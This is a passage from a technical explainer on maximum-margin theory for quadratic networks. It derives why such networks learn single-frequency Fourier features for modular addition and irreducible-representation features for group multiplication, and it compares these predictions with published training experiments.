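We now maximize this over neurons of norm 1. Only the difference between the output weights matters, and the cheapest way to get a given difference is to set w₋ = −w₊. If β is the norm of the output weights, with the sign of w₊, the difference is √2·β. What remains is to maximize 2√2·u₁u₂β subject to u₁² + u₂² + β² = 1. A product of three positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, and applying this to the three squares gives u₁² = u₂² = β² = 1/3. The maximum is

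2√2 / (3√3) = 2√(2/27) ≈ 0.544

The signs must make u₁u₂β positive. Apart from flipping the signs of both input weights, which the square makes irrelevant, this leaves two neurons:

- Neuron A has u = (1, 1)/√3 and w = (1, −1)/√6. It is active when the bits agree and then favors the answer +1.
- Neuron B has u = (1, −1)/√3 and w = (−1, 1)/√6. It is active when the bits differ and then favors the answer −1.

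Neither solves the task alone. Neuron A gives both answers the score 0 when the bits differ, and neuron B does so when they agree. But if we multiply the weights of each by 0.794, the cube root of ½, their outputs are halved and the L2,3 norm of the pair is (½ + ½)^(1/3) = 1. The margins are then:

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct answer | A alone | B alone | A and B, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 1.089 | 0 | 0.544 |
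| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1.089 | 0 | 0.544 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.089 | 0.544 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.089 | 0.544 |
| **Average** | | | **0.544** | **0.544** | **0.544** |

All four examples now have the same margin, so the uniform distribution is a best reply to this network. The network is also a best reply to the uniform distribution, because its average margin is the highest possible. The two form a certificate pair, and the maximum L2,3 margin is 2√(2/27).

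We also get every other maximum-margin network for this task. Such a network can have two or more neurons, but each must be a scaled copy of A or B, possibly with its input signs flipped, and the cubes of the scales must add up to ½ for each type. For example, four neurons of scale 0.63, two of each type, give the same margin. Adding neurons beyond two doesn't raise the margin. With only one neuron, the margin can't be positive, because a single neuron never favors different answers on different inputs.

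The table also shows why the third step of the method is necessary. Neuron A alone has the highest possible average margin, yet it leaves half the examples undecided. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a study of how networks handle inputs longer than those in training, maximizes the average margin as a proxy for the strict one. It reports that the resulting structure describes the trained weights. That may well be true for its task, but a network that maximizes the average margin isn't always a maximum-margin network, and it may not even get every example right.

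### Why the norm contains a cube

In the parity example, we could choose the scales of A and B freely because we used the L2,3 norm. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the two scales (here λ is not the penalty strength). Outputs grow with the cube of the scale, so the network's average margin is 0.544 × (λ₁³ + λ₂³). The L2,3 norm fixes λ₁³ + λ₂³ at 1, so every split between the two neurons gives the same average margin, and we can pick the one that balances the examples.

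The ordinary L2 norm fixes λ₁² + λ₂² instead. The sum of cubes is then largest when one scale is 1 and the other is 0. In the table, "share of A" means its share of the sum of cubes for the L2,3 norm, and of the sum of squares for the L2 norm:

| Share of A | L2,3: average margin | L2,3: worst margin | L2: average margin | L2: worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.544 | 0 | 0.544 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.544 | 0.218 | 0.438 | 0.097 |
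| 50% | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.385 | 0.385 |

Under the L2 norm, the balanced network has the best worst case of the three but the lowest average, so it isn't a best reply to the uniform distribution. It isn't a best reply to any other distribution either, because the best reply under the L2 norm is always a single neuron, and a single neuron can't solve the task. So a maximum-margin network exists under the L2 norm, but it has no certificate pair. In this tiny case, direct calculation shows that the L2 maximum is 0.385, and one A and one B at equal scale attain it. The maximum-margin networks under the two norms therefore use the same types of neurons, although the L2 norm no longer allows several copies of each.

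With an exponent above 3, by contrast, the average is highest when all neurons have the same norm. Only an exponent equal to ν leaves the mixture of neurons unconstrained, and Morwani and colleagues say they chose this exponent for that flexibility.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) gives a more general argument for the same matching, for neurons with ν = 2. A neuron of norm c has the same output as c² copies of a neuron of norm 1, where c² need not be a whole number. A wide network is therefore a mixture of norm-1 neurons, and a bound on the sum of the c² is a bound on the total weight of the mixture. The output is linear in the mixture, so maximizing the margin is a convex problem, even though it isn't convex in the original weights. With c³ in place of c², the argument also covers quadratic neurons under the L2,3 norm. In this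 convex form, the minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that a certificate pair exists if the network is wide enough.

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, ν is 2 and the matching norm is the ordinary L2 norm, which weight decay shrinks. Wei and colleagues note that for such networks with two possible answers and n training examples, n + 1 hidden neurons are enough to reach the largest margin that any width allows. For quadratic networks, the matching norm is L2,3 rather than L2, so a theorem about the largest L2,3 margin doesn't by itself predict what a quadratic network learns under ordinary weight decay, though the parity example suggests that the neurons could look much the same.

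### Parity with irrelevant bits

Morwani and colleagues extend the parity result to a harder task, sparse parity. The input has n bits, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k bits matter. Its neurons raise their input to the power k instead of squaring it, so ν = k + 1 and the matching norm is L2,k+1.

The calculation follows the same path as for two bits. Multiplying out (u₁x₁ + … + uₙxₙ)^k produces many products of k bits, some with repetitions. The expected margin is an average of these products times the correct answer, and over all inputs this average is zero unless a product contains each relevant bit exactly once. There are k! ways to form that product, so the expected margin of a neuron is

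√2 · k! · (product of the k relevant input weights) · β

Weights on irrelevant bits use up norm and contribute nothing, so in an optimal neuron they are zero. The k relevant weights and β must all have the same absolute value, which is 1/√(k + 1) for a neuron of norm 1. Combining 2^(k−1) such neurons, one for each essentially different pattern of signs, cancels every unwanted product and gives all examples the same margin. The theorem states that, with at least this many neurons, the maximum margin is

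γ\* = k! · √(2(k + 1)^−(k+1))

The margin is 0.544 for k = 2, as before, and 0.607 for k = 4. It doesn't depend on the number of irrelevant bits. By the same theorem, every network with this margin consists only of neurons of the kind just described. These neurons have no weight on irrelevant bits and equal absolute weights on the relevant ones. Their output weights are opposite to each other, and their sign matches the product of the input signs.

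To test this, Morwani and colleagues trained a 40-neuron network on the case n = 10 and k = 4, using gradient descent for 30,000 steps and an L2,5 penalty of strength 0.001. The normalized margin approached the predicted value, and the neurons with the largest norms had the predicted weights. (The main text calls this network quartic, while the appendix calls it quadratic. Quartic must be right, because a sum of squared neurons can't compute a four-bit parity.) The theorem requires only eight neurons here, so the network had enough spare neurons to represent other solutions. Still, the experiment covered only one small setting and used exactly the kind of penalty that the theory assumes.

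### More than two answers

Modular addition has p possible answers, and with more than two the reduction to single neurons breaks down. Which wrong answer scores highest, and so sets the margin, depends on all the neurons together. Suppose two neurons contribute these scores on some example:

| | Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Margin | Class-weighted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
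| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each neuron has margin 0, but together they have margin 1. Judged one at a time by their margins, both would look useless.

Morwani and colleagues get around this with the class-weighted margin, shown in the table's last column. It is the correct answer's score minus a weighted average of the wrong answers' scores. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and may differ from example to example. In the table, both are ½. Because a weighted average is linear, the neurons' contributions add up again. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, liken the idea to label smoothing, a training technique that gives the wrong answers a small share of the target probability.

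An average is never higher than the maximum, so the class-weighted margin is never smaller than the true margin. The two are equal exactly when all the wrong answers with positive weight tie for the highest wrong score, as they do in the bottom row of the table. If θ\* maximizes the average class-weighted margin under q\*, and this tie holds for θ\* on every example that q\* can draw, the earlier argument goes through with one extra step:

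worst margin of θ ≤ average margin of θ ≤ average class-weighted margin of θ ≤ average class-weighted margin of θ\* = average margin of θ\* = worst margin of θ\*

In the game, the second player now chooses a wrong answer as well as an example. The certificate still describes every maximum-margin network. Each one consists only of neurons that maximize the expected class-weighted margin, and it gives the same score to all wrong answers with positive weight.

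This method requires a second guess, for the class weights. For modular addition with a prime p, equal weights are the natural choice, again because of symmetry. Multiplying a, b and every answer by the same nonzero residue keeps correct sums correct but can turn an error of 1 into an error of any other nonzero amount, so there is no reason to weight some wrong answers more than others.

Permutations lack this symmetry, and equal weights fail. Morwani and colleagues found that the best single neurons would then indicate only whether the product is an even or odd permutation (one made of an even or odd number of swaps). No combination of such neurons can pick out the right answer among the 120 permutations in S5, so the third step of the method fails. The weights have to depend on the kind of error, and finding suitable ones is a substantial part of the proof for groups.

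The method extends more easily to additional inputs, and Li and colleagues apply it to sums of k residues instead of two. Their neurons raise the summed input to the power k, so the matching norm is L2,k+1, as for sparse parity. Equal class weights still work.

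## Why the maximum-margin network for modular addition uses Fourier features

For modular addition, the certificate method reduces to finding the lists u, v and w for a single neuron, with a total norm of 1, that maximize the expected class-weighted margin when all examples and all wrong answers count equally. Morwani and colleagues find the best neurons using a Fourier transform and two standard inequalities, then combine them into a network.

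### The theorem

The theorem concerns the quadratic network without biases, with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. The data is the full addition table for an odd prime p. Under these conditions the maximum L2,3 margin is

γ\* = √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

and every network that reaches it has two properties:

- Each neuron with nonzero weights is a single-frequency neuron. Its lists are u_a = s·cos(2πja/p + φ1), v_b = s·cos(2πjb/p + φ2) and w_c = s·cos(2πjc/p + φ3), with the same size s and the same frequency j in all three, and φ1 + φ2 = φ3.
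- Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

For p = 71, the theorem requires 280 neurons, and the margin is 0.272 / (8.43 × 70), or about 0.00046. The margin is this small because the norm is 1. At a norm of 13, the correct answer leads by about 1.

### A neuron's margin as a sum over frequencies

A neuron adds (u_a + v_b)² w_c to the score of answer c. Adding a constant to the list w would shift every answer's score equally, which uses norm without changing the margin, so w averages to zero in the best neurons. This simplifies the calculation in two ways.

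First, the neuron's scores for the p possible answers add up to zero on every input. The wrong answers' average score is therefore −1/(p − 1) times the correct answer's score, so the class-weighted margin is p/(p − 1) times the correct answer's score.

Second, most of the square drops out. The average of u_a² w_{a+b} over the whole table is zero, because for any fixed a, the index a + b runs through every residue as b does. The same holds for v_b² w_{a+b}. Only the mixed term 2u_a v_b is left, and the expected margin of the neuron is

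(2p/(p − 1)) · average over a and b of u_a v_b w_{a+b}

Now write each list as a sum of waves, with û(j) for the Fourier transform of u at frequency j. Multiplying out gives many products of three waves, one from each list. Averaged over a, such a product is zero unless the waves from u and w have matching frequencies, and averaging over b requires the same of v and w. What survives is

2/((p − 1)p²) · sum over j ≠ 0 of û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

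A frequency in u contributes to the expected margin only if v and w also contain it, so a neuron with only frequency 1 in its input weights and only frequency 2 in its output weights has an expected margin of zero.

The phase rule comes from the same formula. The weights are real numbers, so the terms for j and −j are complex conjugates and add up to a real number. If φ1, φ2 and φ3 are the phases at frequency j, the expected margin becomes

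4/((p − 1)p²) · sum over j from 1 to (p − 1)/2 of |û(j)| |v̂(j)| |ŵ(j)| cos(φ1 + φ2 − φ3)

Changing a phase does not change the norm, so the best phases at every frequency are those that make the cosine 1, which requires φ1 + φ2 = φ3. If φ1 + φ2 differs from φ3 by 60 degrees, the margin halves, and at 90 degrees it is zero. Gromov wrote this rule into weights by hand and then found it in trained networks.

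### Why the best neuron has one frequency

The remaining problem is how to divide a fixed total among the frequencies. By Plancherel's theorem, the squared magnitudes of a list's Fourier coefficients add up to p times the sum of the squares of its entries, so the total for a neuron of norm 1 is p. (The outline in the paper's main text gives this total as 1, but the appendix has the correct value.) Half of it goes to the mirror-image frequencies, which leaves p/2 for the frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2. Let z(j) = |û(j)|² + |v̂(j)|² + |ŵ(j)|² be the part of the total at frequency j.

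For a given z(j), the product |û(j)| |v̂(j)| |ŵ(j)| is largest when the three factors are equal, and it is then (z(j)/3)^(3/2). The exponent is greater than 1, so twice the budget brings in 2.83 times the margin. It's always better to move budget from one frequency to another that already has as much or more, until a single frequency has everything. A neuron that divides its budget evenly among n frequencies keeps only 1/√n of the possible margin:

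| Frequencies sharing the budget | Share of the best expected margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 35 (all of them, for p = 71) | 17% |

With the whole budget at one frequency, the expected margin is 4/((p − 1)p²) · (p/6)^(3/2), which simplifies to the theorem's γ\*. Every frequency gives the same margin, so nothing so far favors one over another.

The calculation needs p to be odd, but it doesn't otherwise use the fact that p is prime. With an even modulus n, the frequency n/2 equals its own negative mod n, and a neuron using only that frequency would have √2 times the expected margin of a neuron with the same norm at any other single frequency. But its weights would alternate between two values, so it could only distinguish even sums from odd ones. Equal class weights would then fail the same way they do for permutations.

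### Building the network

The proof still has to combine the best neurons into a network in which every example has the same margin and all wrong answers tie. The target is the wave cos(ω(a + b − c)) with ω = 2πj/p. It expands into four products, each with one factor for a, one for b and one for c. Two quadratic neurons can compute such a product, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. The phases are:

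| Product | First neuron (φ1, φ2, φ3) | Second neuron (φ1, φ2, φ3) |
|---|---|---|
| cos ωa · cos ωb · cos ωc | 0°, 0°, 0° | 0°, 180°, 180° |
| −sin ωa · sin ωb · cos ωc | 90°, −90°, 0° | 90°, 90°, 180° |
| sin ωa · cos ωb · sin ωc | −90°, 0°, −90° | −90°, 180°, 90° |
| cos ωa · sin ωb · sin ωc | 0°, −90°, −90° | 0°, 90°, 90° |

Each row satisfies the phase rule. These are the eight neurons from the earlier example with p = 7, except for sign flips that the squaring cancels. There are eight neurons for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, or 4(p − 1) neurons in total.

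If all neurons have the same size, the network's scores are proportional to the sum of cos(2πj(a + b − c)/p) over all frequencies j. That sum is (p − 1)/2 at the correct answer and −½ at every wrong one, whatever a and b are. So all examples have the same margin, all wrong answers tie, and the network consists only of optimal neurons. Together with the uniform distribution it forms a certificate pair, which proves that γ\* is the maximum. (Morwani and colleagues print 0 instead of −½ for the wrong answers, and Li and colleagues repeat this. The proof needs only the tie, so it still works, but −½ is the value that leads to the stated margin.)

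A width of 4(p − 1) is sufficient but not necessary. Six neurons per frequency are enough, for example with φ1 = 60°·m, φ2 = 240°·m and φ3 = 300°·m for m from 0 to 5, because every unwanted term still cancels. So 3(p − 1) neurons can reach the maximum margin.

Some such condition is necessary, though, because the proof depends on neurons cancelling one another's errors. In the extreme case, the single ReLU neuron that Memana studied can't fill in the table correctly, so it has no positive margin to maximize. From some starting weights, it learns to respond to only one entry of the table, and its Fourier power is divided equally among all frequencies. Memana notes that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a far wider network.

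### Why every frequency must appear

If all frequencies are equally good for a single neuron, why can't the network use just one? In the p = 7 example, the correct answer led by about 0.38 with frequency 1 alone and by 3.5 (3 against −0.5) with all three frequencies. But that comparison isn't fair yet, because the second network is larger. At equal L2,3 norm, a network with one frequency can make its wave three times as high as each wave in a network with three. The normalized margins are:

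| Frequencies used, p = 7 | Lead over the average wrong answer | Lead over the best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0171 | 0.0055 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.0171 | 0.0117 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.0171 | 0.0171 |

The average doesn't change, since every neuron involved is optimal. But the true margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer, and additional frequencies help because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores the same, so the true margin equals the average. Leaving frequencies out reduces the margin more as p grows. A single-frequency network for p = 71 would get every sum right, but with only 0.4 percent of the maximum margin.

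The general proof uses the fact that in any maximum-margin network, every example has the margin γ\* and all wrong answers tie. The score of c on the input (a, b) must therefore have the form

F(a, b) + γ\* · (1 if c = a + b, otherwise 0)

where F can be any function of the inputs. The second part is a spike at the correct answer. Like a one-hot list, it contains every frequency in equal measure. A neuron of frequency j can supply only the part of the spike at frequency j, so each frequency needs at least one neuron.

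This argument also implies constraints that the theorem doesn't state. Because the spike contains all frequencies equally, the cubed norms of the neurons must add up to the same total at each frequency. Because nothing else in the scores may depend on c, the unwanted terms from the squaring must cancel exactly within each frequency. This requires at least three neurons per frequency, with phases that balance around the circle, as researchers had already observed in trained networks. The sizes of individual neurons remain free, so the L2,3 margin doesn't explain why He and colleagues found neurons of nearly equal size in their ReLU networks.

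The theorem's second property also agrees with McCracken and colleagues' finding that networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs use all frequencies. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, which have a different architecture and use only a handful of frequencies.

### A correct network without preferred frequencies

The lookup table described earlier, which has no preferred frequency, shows that quadratic networks can do modular addition without sinusoidal features. If they couldn't, the theorem would be of little interest. Edelman and colleagues raise this concern themselves, because replacing ReLU with quadratic neurons might have left only one solution.

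Morwani and colleagues say that such solutions have a lower margin but don't give a figure. It is easy to calculate. On every input, the correct answer scores 1 and all the others 0. In each of the 2p² neurons, u and v have norm 1 and w has norm ¼, so the cubed norms add up to about 5.92p². This gives a normalized margin of 1/(5.92p²). Rescaling the three lists within each neuron, so that they have equal norms but the same output, improves it to 0.385/p². For p = 71:

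| Network | Normalized L2,3 margin | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table as published | 0.000033 | 7% |
| Lookup table, rescaled | 0.000076 | 17% |
| Single-frequency neurons, all frequencies | 0.00046 | 100% |

The lookup table reaches only 17 percent of the maximum margin because each one-hot neuron spreads its norm over all 35 frequencies (see the earlier table). None of the shortfall comes from phase, since a one-hot neuron for a correct entry obeys the phase rule at every frequency. To reach the same margin as the network of waves, the rescaled lookup table needs 1.8 times the norm. This disadvantage grows with the modulus p, since the lookup table's share of the maximum margin is roughly √(2/p).

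So a network can be correct without using waves, but waves give the smallest norm for a given margin. The lookup table needs more than the 500 neurons that Morwani and colleagues used in their experiments. Correct networks with impure waves certainly exist at that width, though, because a small enough change to the weights of a network with a positive margin leaves every answer right. Morwani and colleagues don't address whether a network of that width could be correct without favoring any frequencies.

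### Trained networks compared with the prediction

Morwani and colleagues trained two networks with 500 neurons each on the full addition table for p = 71. One used quadratic neurons with an L2,3 penalty, and the other used ReLU neurons with an ordinary L2 penalty. Both penalties had a strength of 0.0001. Training took 40,000 steps of gradient descent. The gradient shrinks exponentially as the loss falls, so they doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2.

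The purity of each neuron's wave was measured as the share of its input weights' Fourier power at the strongest frequency. At the start of training, these shares were random.

| | Quadratic, L2,3 penalty | ReLU, L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the strongest frequency after training | almost exactly 1 for all neurons | mostly around 0.9 |
| Neurons per frequency | close to uniform | close to uniform |

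The normalized margin of the quadratic network rose during training and leveled off at the predicted value. Edelman and colleagues show the same curve for p = 23, where the theorem predicts 0.0026. This is strong evidence because the prediction depends only on p, so the researchers could not have fitted it to the data. The measured margin is also consistent with the measured purity. By the budget calculation, quadratic neurons with only 90 percent of their power at one frequency could reach at most 89 percent of the maximum margin, so a network close to the maximum must have nearly pure waves.

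The theorem applies only to quadratic neurons, so the value of 0.9 for ReLU neurons doesn't test it. Edelman and colleagues suspect that the ReLU activation makes the waves less pure, but the two runs can't confirm this because they differ in both activation and penalty. The ReLU run shows, however, that single frequencies can dominate without the L2,3 penalty that the theory assumes.

The nearly uniform distribution of neurons over frequencies also differs slightly from what the proof requires. The proof fixes the sum of the neurons' cubed norms at each frequency, not the number of neurons, and the two agree only if the neurons have similar norms. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* also reports a nearly equal number of neurons per frequency, again for networks trained on the full table.

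Training on the full table matches the theorem's conditions but leaves no pairs for testing. The experiments therefore show which solution these networks reach, but not whether they would have generalized from part of the data.

### Sums of more than two numbers

For the sums of k residues that Li and colleagues study, with neurons that raise their input to the power k, the theorem has the same form. The best neuron has one frequency throughout, and the phase of its output list is the sum of its k input phases. With at least 2^(2k−2) · (p − 1) neurons, the maximum L2,k+1 margin is

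γ\* = 2 · k! / ((2k + 2)^((k+1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((k−1)/2))

and every frequency appears in every network that attains it. For k = 2, both formulas reduce to those of Morwani and colleagues.

The derivation for k inputs is nearly the same. Any product that leaves out an input averages to zero, so only the product of all k inputs remains, and it appears k! times in the k-th power. The expected margin is then a sum over frequencies of products of k + 1 Fourier coefficients. A budget of z(j) at one frequency contributes an amount proportional to z(j)^((k+1)/2), so spreading the budget across frequencies reduces the margin more as k grows. Dividing it equally between two frequencies leaves 71 percent of the margin for k = 2, 50 percent for k = 3 and 25 percent for k = 5.

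The exponential width comes from the construction. The wave cos(ω(a₁ + … + a_k − c)) expands into 2^k products, and each takes 2^(k−1) neurons with different signs, as in sparse parity. That makes 2^(2k−1) neurons per frequency. Li and colleagues trained networks of exactly the resulting width for three, four and five inputs:

| Inputs | p | Entries in the full table | Neurons per frequency | Total neurons | Predicted margin |
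|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 | 912,673 | 32 | 1,536 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 47 | 4,879,681 | 128 | 2,944 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 23 | 6,436,343 | 512 | 5,632 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

In all three cases, nearly all of each neuron's Fourier power ended up at one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies. Unlike Morwani and colleagues, they trained on a random half of the table, so the pattern also appears when the data doesn't have the full symmetry that the proof uses. They compare the weights, but not the margin, with the theory. It's unclear how closely the training matched the theory, since they describe stochastic gradient descent in the main text but list settings in the appendix for AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

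In one-layer transformers with 160 attention heads trained on the same kind of task, the attention weights form two-dimensional cosine patterns. This is consistent with networks learning Fourier features, but the theorem doesn't cover attention.

In two-layer transformers, grokking became less pronounced as the number of inputs rose from two to five, and Li and colleagues present this as consistent with their analysis. This claim is weaker, because they also lowered the modulus from 97 to 5 to keep the tables at roughly equal size. The tables still range from 3,125 to 29,791 entries, so the number of inputs, the modulus and the table size all changed at once. Li and colleagues concede that the theorem offers intuition for this result but can't fully explain it.

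Li and colleagues acknowledge that their width bound may not be the tightest, and the six-neuron construction shows that it isn't for k = 2. The task also doesn't require exponential width. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a network that needs only 2p sine neurons for any fixed number of inputs. Its first layer stores an angle for each residue and adds the angles. The sine of the total is a wave in the sum of the inputs, so the network needs no products. The correct answer scores p and every other answer scores 0.

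The first-layer weights of that network are linear ramps that jump back after each full turn, and the waves arise only in the activation. The construction has a large margin, but the theorem doesn't prove that the margin is the largest possible. The construction still shows that the form of the weights depends on the activation. Polynomial neurons have to form the sum's wave from products, so their weights must already contain waves.

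## Why the maximum-margin network for a finite group uses irreducible representations

The proof for modular addition relies on two properties of waves. Every list of weights splits into waves in exactly one way, and the angle-addition formulas turn a wave of a + b into products of waves of a and b. The matrix entries of any finite group's irreps have very similar properties, which Morwani and colleagues use to extend their theorem to group multiplication.

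### Matrix entries in place of waves

Take the six permutations of three objects. If we choose coordinates in the plane so that s12 turns (x, y) into (x, −y), the irreps give these six lists:

| Matrix entry | e | r | r² | s12 | s13 | s23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Triangle, top left | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
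| Triangle, top right | 0 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Triangle, bottom left | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Triangle, bottom right | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rows are at right angles to one another. The squares of the entries in a row add up to 6 for each of the two one-dimensional irreps and to 3 for the triangle irrep. In general they add up to |G|/d, where |G| is the number of group elements and d is the dimension of the irrep. An irrep of dimension d gives d² rows, and all the irreps together give |G| rows, so the rows form a basis for functions on the group.

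Matrix multiplication takes the place of the angle-addition formulas. Because R(ab) = R(a)R(b),

R(ab)_ik = sum over j of R(a)_ij · R(b)_jk

so each entry at ab is a sum of d products of entries of the same irrep at a and b.

The count of |G| lists is correct only if the real irreps don't split further over the complex numbers. This holds for the symmetric groups, such as S3, S4 and S5. But a cyclic group of odd order has real irreps that do split, because a rotation by the angle θ splits into the numbers exp(iθ) and exp(−iθ). The group theorem assumes irreps that don't split, so it doesn't include modular addition as a special case, although the two proofs follow the same steps.

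### The theorem

The network is again the quadratic one, and the data is the full multiplication table. In the sums below, d runs over the dimensions of the non-trivial irreps, and χ is the character of each. The theorem has two conditions:

- The network has at least 2 · sum of d³ neurons.
- For every group element g except the identity, the sum of d^1.5 · χ(g) is negative.

The maximum L2,3 margin is then

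γ\* = 2 / (3√(3|G|) · sum of d^2.5)

In every network that reaches the maximum margin, each neuron's three weight lists are combinations of the matrix entries of a single non-trivial irreducible representation, and every non-trivial irreducible representation appears in at least one neuron.

S5 has 120 elements and irreps of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The cubes of the dimensions of the nontrivial irreps add up to 1 + 64 + 64 + 125 + 125 + 216 = 595, so the theorem requires twice that many neurons, or 1,190. The sum of d^2.5 over the same irreps is 1 + 32 + 32 + 55.9 + 55.9 + 88.2 = 265, so the margin is 0.0351/265, or about 0.000133.

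### How a neuron's margin separates by irrep

As in modular addition, only the mixed term 2u_a v_b of the square matters. Suppose w contains the entry R(c)_ik. At the correct answer c = ab, this entry is the sum over j of the products R(a)_ij R(b)_jk. When we average over the table, each of these products is orthogonal to every term of u_a v_b except the multiple of R(a)_ij R(b)_jk. So an irrep contributes to the expected margin only if u, v and w all contain it, and the contributions of different irreps add up.

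For given sizes of u, v and w within one irrep, the contribution is largest when there are three unit vectors x, y and z such that

u_a ∝ x·R(a)y, v_b ∝ y·R(b)z, w_c ∝ x·R(c)z

The shared vectors serve the same purpose as the phase rule. If R(a) rotates the plane, these lists are cosines whose phases satisfy φ1 + φ2 = φ3. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that gradient flow on an approximate loss leads to neurons of this form.

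The contribution grows as the 3/2 power of the irrep's share of the norm budget, so dividing the budget among several irreps lowers the margin, as it did for frequencies. The best neurons therefore use one irrep each. But irreps, unlike frequencies, do not all give the same margin. An entry R(ab)_ik is a sum of d products, and a neuron can supply only one of them, which divides its expected margin by √d. Giving all wrong answers equal class weights therefore fails for permutations, because a neuron for the six-dimensional irrep of S5 then has only 41 percent of the expected margin of a neuron for the sign irrep.

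Morwani and colleagues correct this by weighting the wrong answers according to the kind of error. An error here is the group element that turns the correct answer into the wrong one. Two errors are of the same kind if they are in the same conjugacy class, which for permutations means that they consist of cycles of the same lengths. (A k-cycle moves k objects around a ring.) Characters are constant on these classes. All irreps become equally good if the weight of an error g is

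−(sum of d^1.5 · χ(g)) / (sum of d^2.5)

A weight can't be negative, and this is where the theorem's condition on characters comes from. For S5 the numbers are:

| Error | Number of such errors | Sum of d^1.5 · χ | Share of the class weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One swap | 10 | −1 | 4% |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | −6.03 | 34% |
| 3-cycle | 20 | −5.36 | 40% |
| 4-cycle | 30 | −1 | 11% |
| 5-cycle | 24 | −0.30 | 3% |
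| 3-cycle and a swap | 20 | −1 | 8% |

All six sums are negative, so the theorem applies, though the 5-cycles only just pass.

Two quadratic neurons can compute one product R(a)_ij R(b)_jk R(c)_ik. Adding these products over all i, j and k gives the trace of R(a)R(b)R(c)⁻¹, which is χ(abc⁻¹). An irrep of dimension d therefore takes 2d³ neurons. If each irrep's character is weighted by d, the total score is proportional to |G| − 1 at the correct answer and −1 at every wrong one. All wrong answers therefore have the same score on every input, which completes the certificate.

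As with the frequencies, every irrep has to appear because the spike at the correct answer contains all of them. The argument also implies a condition that is not part of the theorem, that the cubed norms of each irrep's neurons must add up to a share of the total proportional to d^2.5.

### Networks trained on S3, S4 and S5

Morwani and colleagues trained quadratic networks with an L2,3 penalty on three full multiplication tables:

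| Group | Elements | Dimensions of the non-trivial irreps | Required width | Trained width | Predicted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 6 | 1, 2 | 18 | 30 | 0.0236 |
| S4 | 24 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 126 | 200 | 0.00208 |
| S5 | 120 | 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 1,190 | 2,000 | 0.000133 |

The S3 and S4 networks trained for 50,000 steps of gradient descent with a penalty of 10⁻⁷. The S5 network trained for 75,000 steps on random batches of 1,000 examples, with a penalty of 10⁻⁵. In all three networks, the normalized margin approached the predicted value. Each neuron's weights started as a random mixture of irreps and ended up concentrated in one.

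As with modular addition, the match in the margin is good evidence. Morwani and colleagues also point out that irreps of higher dimension ended up with more neurons, as in their construction. This is weaker evidence, because random starting weights already favor the larger irreps in much the same proportions. For S5:

| Irrep | Expected share of the squared weights at the start | Share of the cubed norms at the maximum margin | Share of the neurons in the construction |
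|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Each of dimension 4 | 13% | 12% | 11% |
| Each of dimension 5 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Dimension 6 | 30% | 33% | 36% |

If each neuron settled on an irrep with probability equal to that irrep's initial share, the counts would be nearly the same. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* also reports more neurons at higher-dimensional irreps for S4, and attributes this to the starting weights.

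For comparison, the lookup table for S5 needs 28,800 neurons and reaches 20 percent of the maximum margin when its weights are optimally rescaled.

### When the condition on characters fails

The condition holds for the permutation groups up to S5 and fails for S6. At a 5-cycle, the only non-trivial irreps of S6 with a nonzero character are the sign irrep, two of dimension 9 and one of dimension 16. Their characters are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Weighting each character by the irrep's dimension to the power 3/2 gives a sum of 1 − 27 − 27 + 64 = 11. Making all irreps equally good would therefore require a negative weight on 5-cycle errors.

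Morwani and colleagues' method for such cases starts by choosing some of the irreps and equally many kinds of error. It then solves one set of linear equations for class weights that make the chosen irreps equally good, and another for neuron sizes that make the chosen errors tie. The result is a certificate if no weight or size is negative, no other irrep gives better neurons, and no other error scores higher. In that case, the maximum-margin network contains only the chosen irreps, and only some of the wrong answers tie for the highest wrong score.

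The paper doesn't prove that a suitable selection always exists. Even so, each neuron uses a single irrep if the network is wide enough. The separation by irrep works for any class weights that depend only on the kind of error, and the minimax theorem and the symmetry of the multiplication table guarantee that some weights of this form are optimal.

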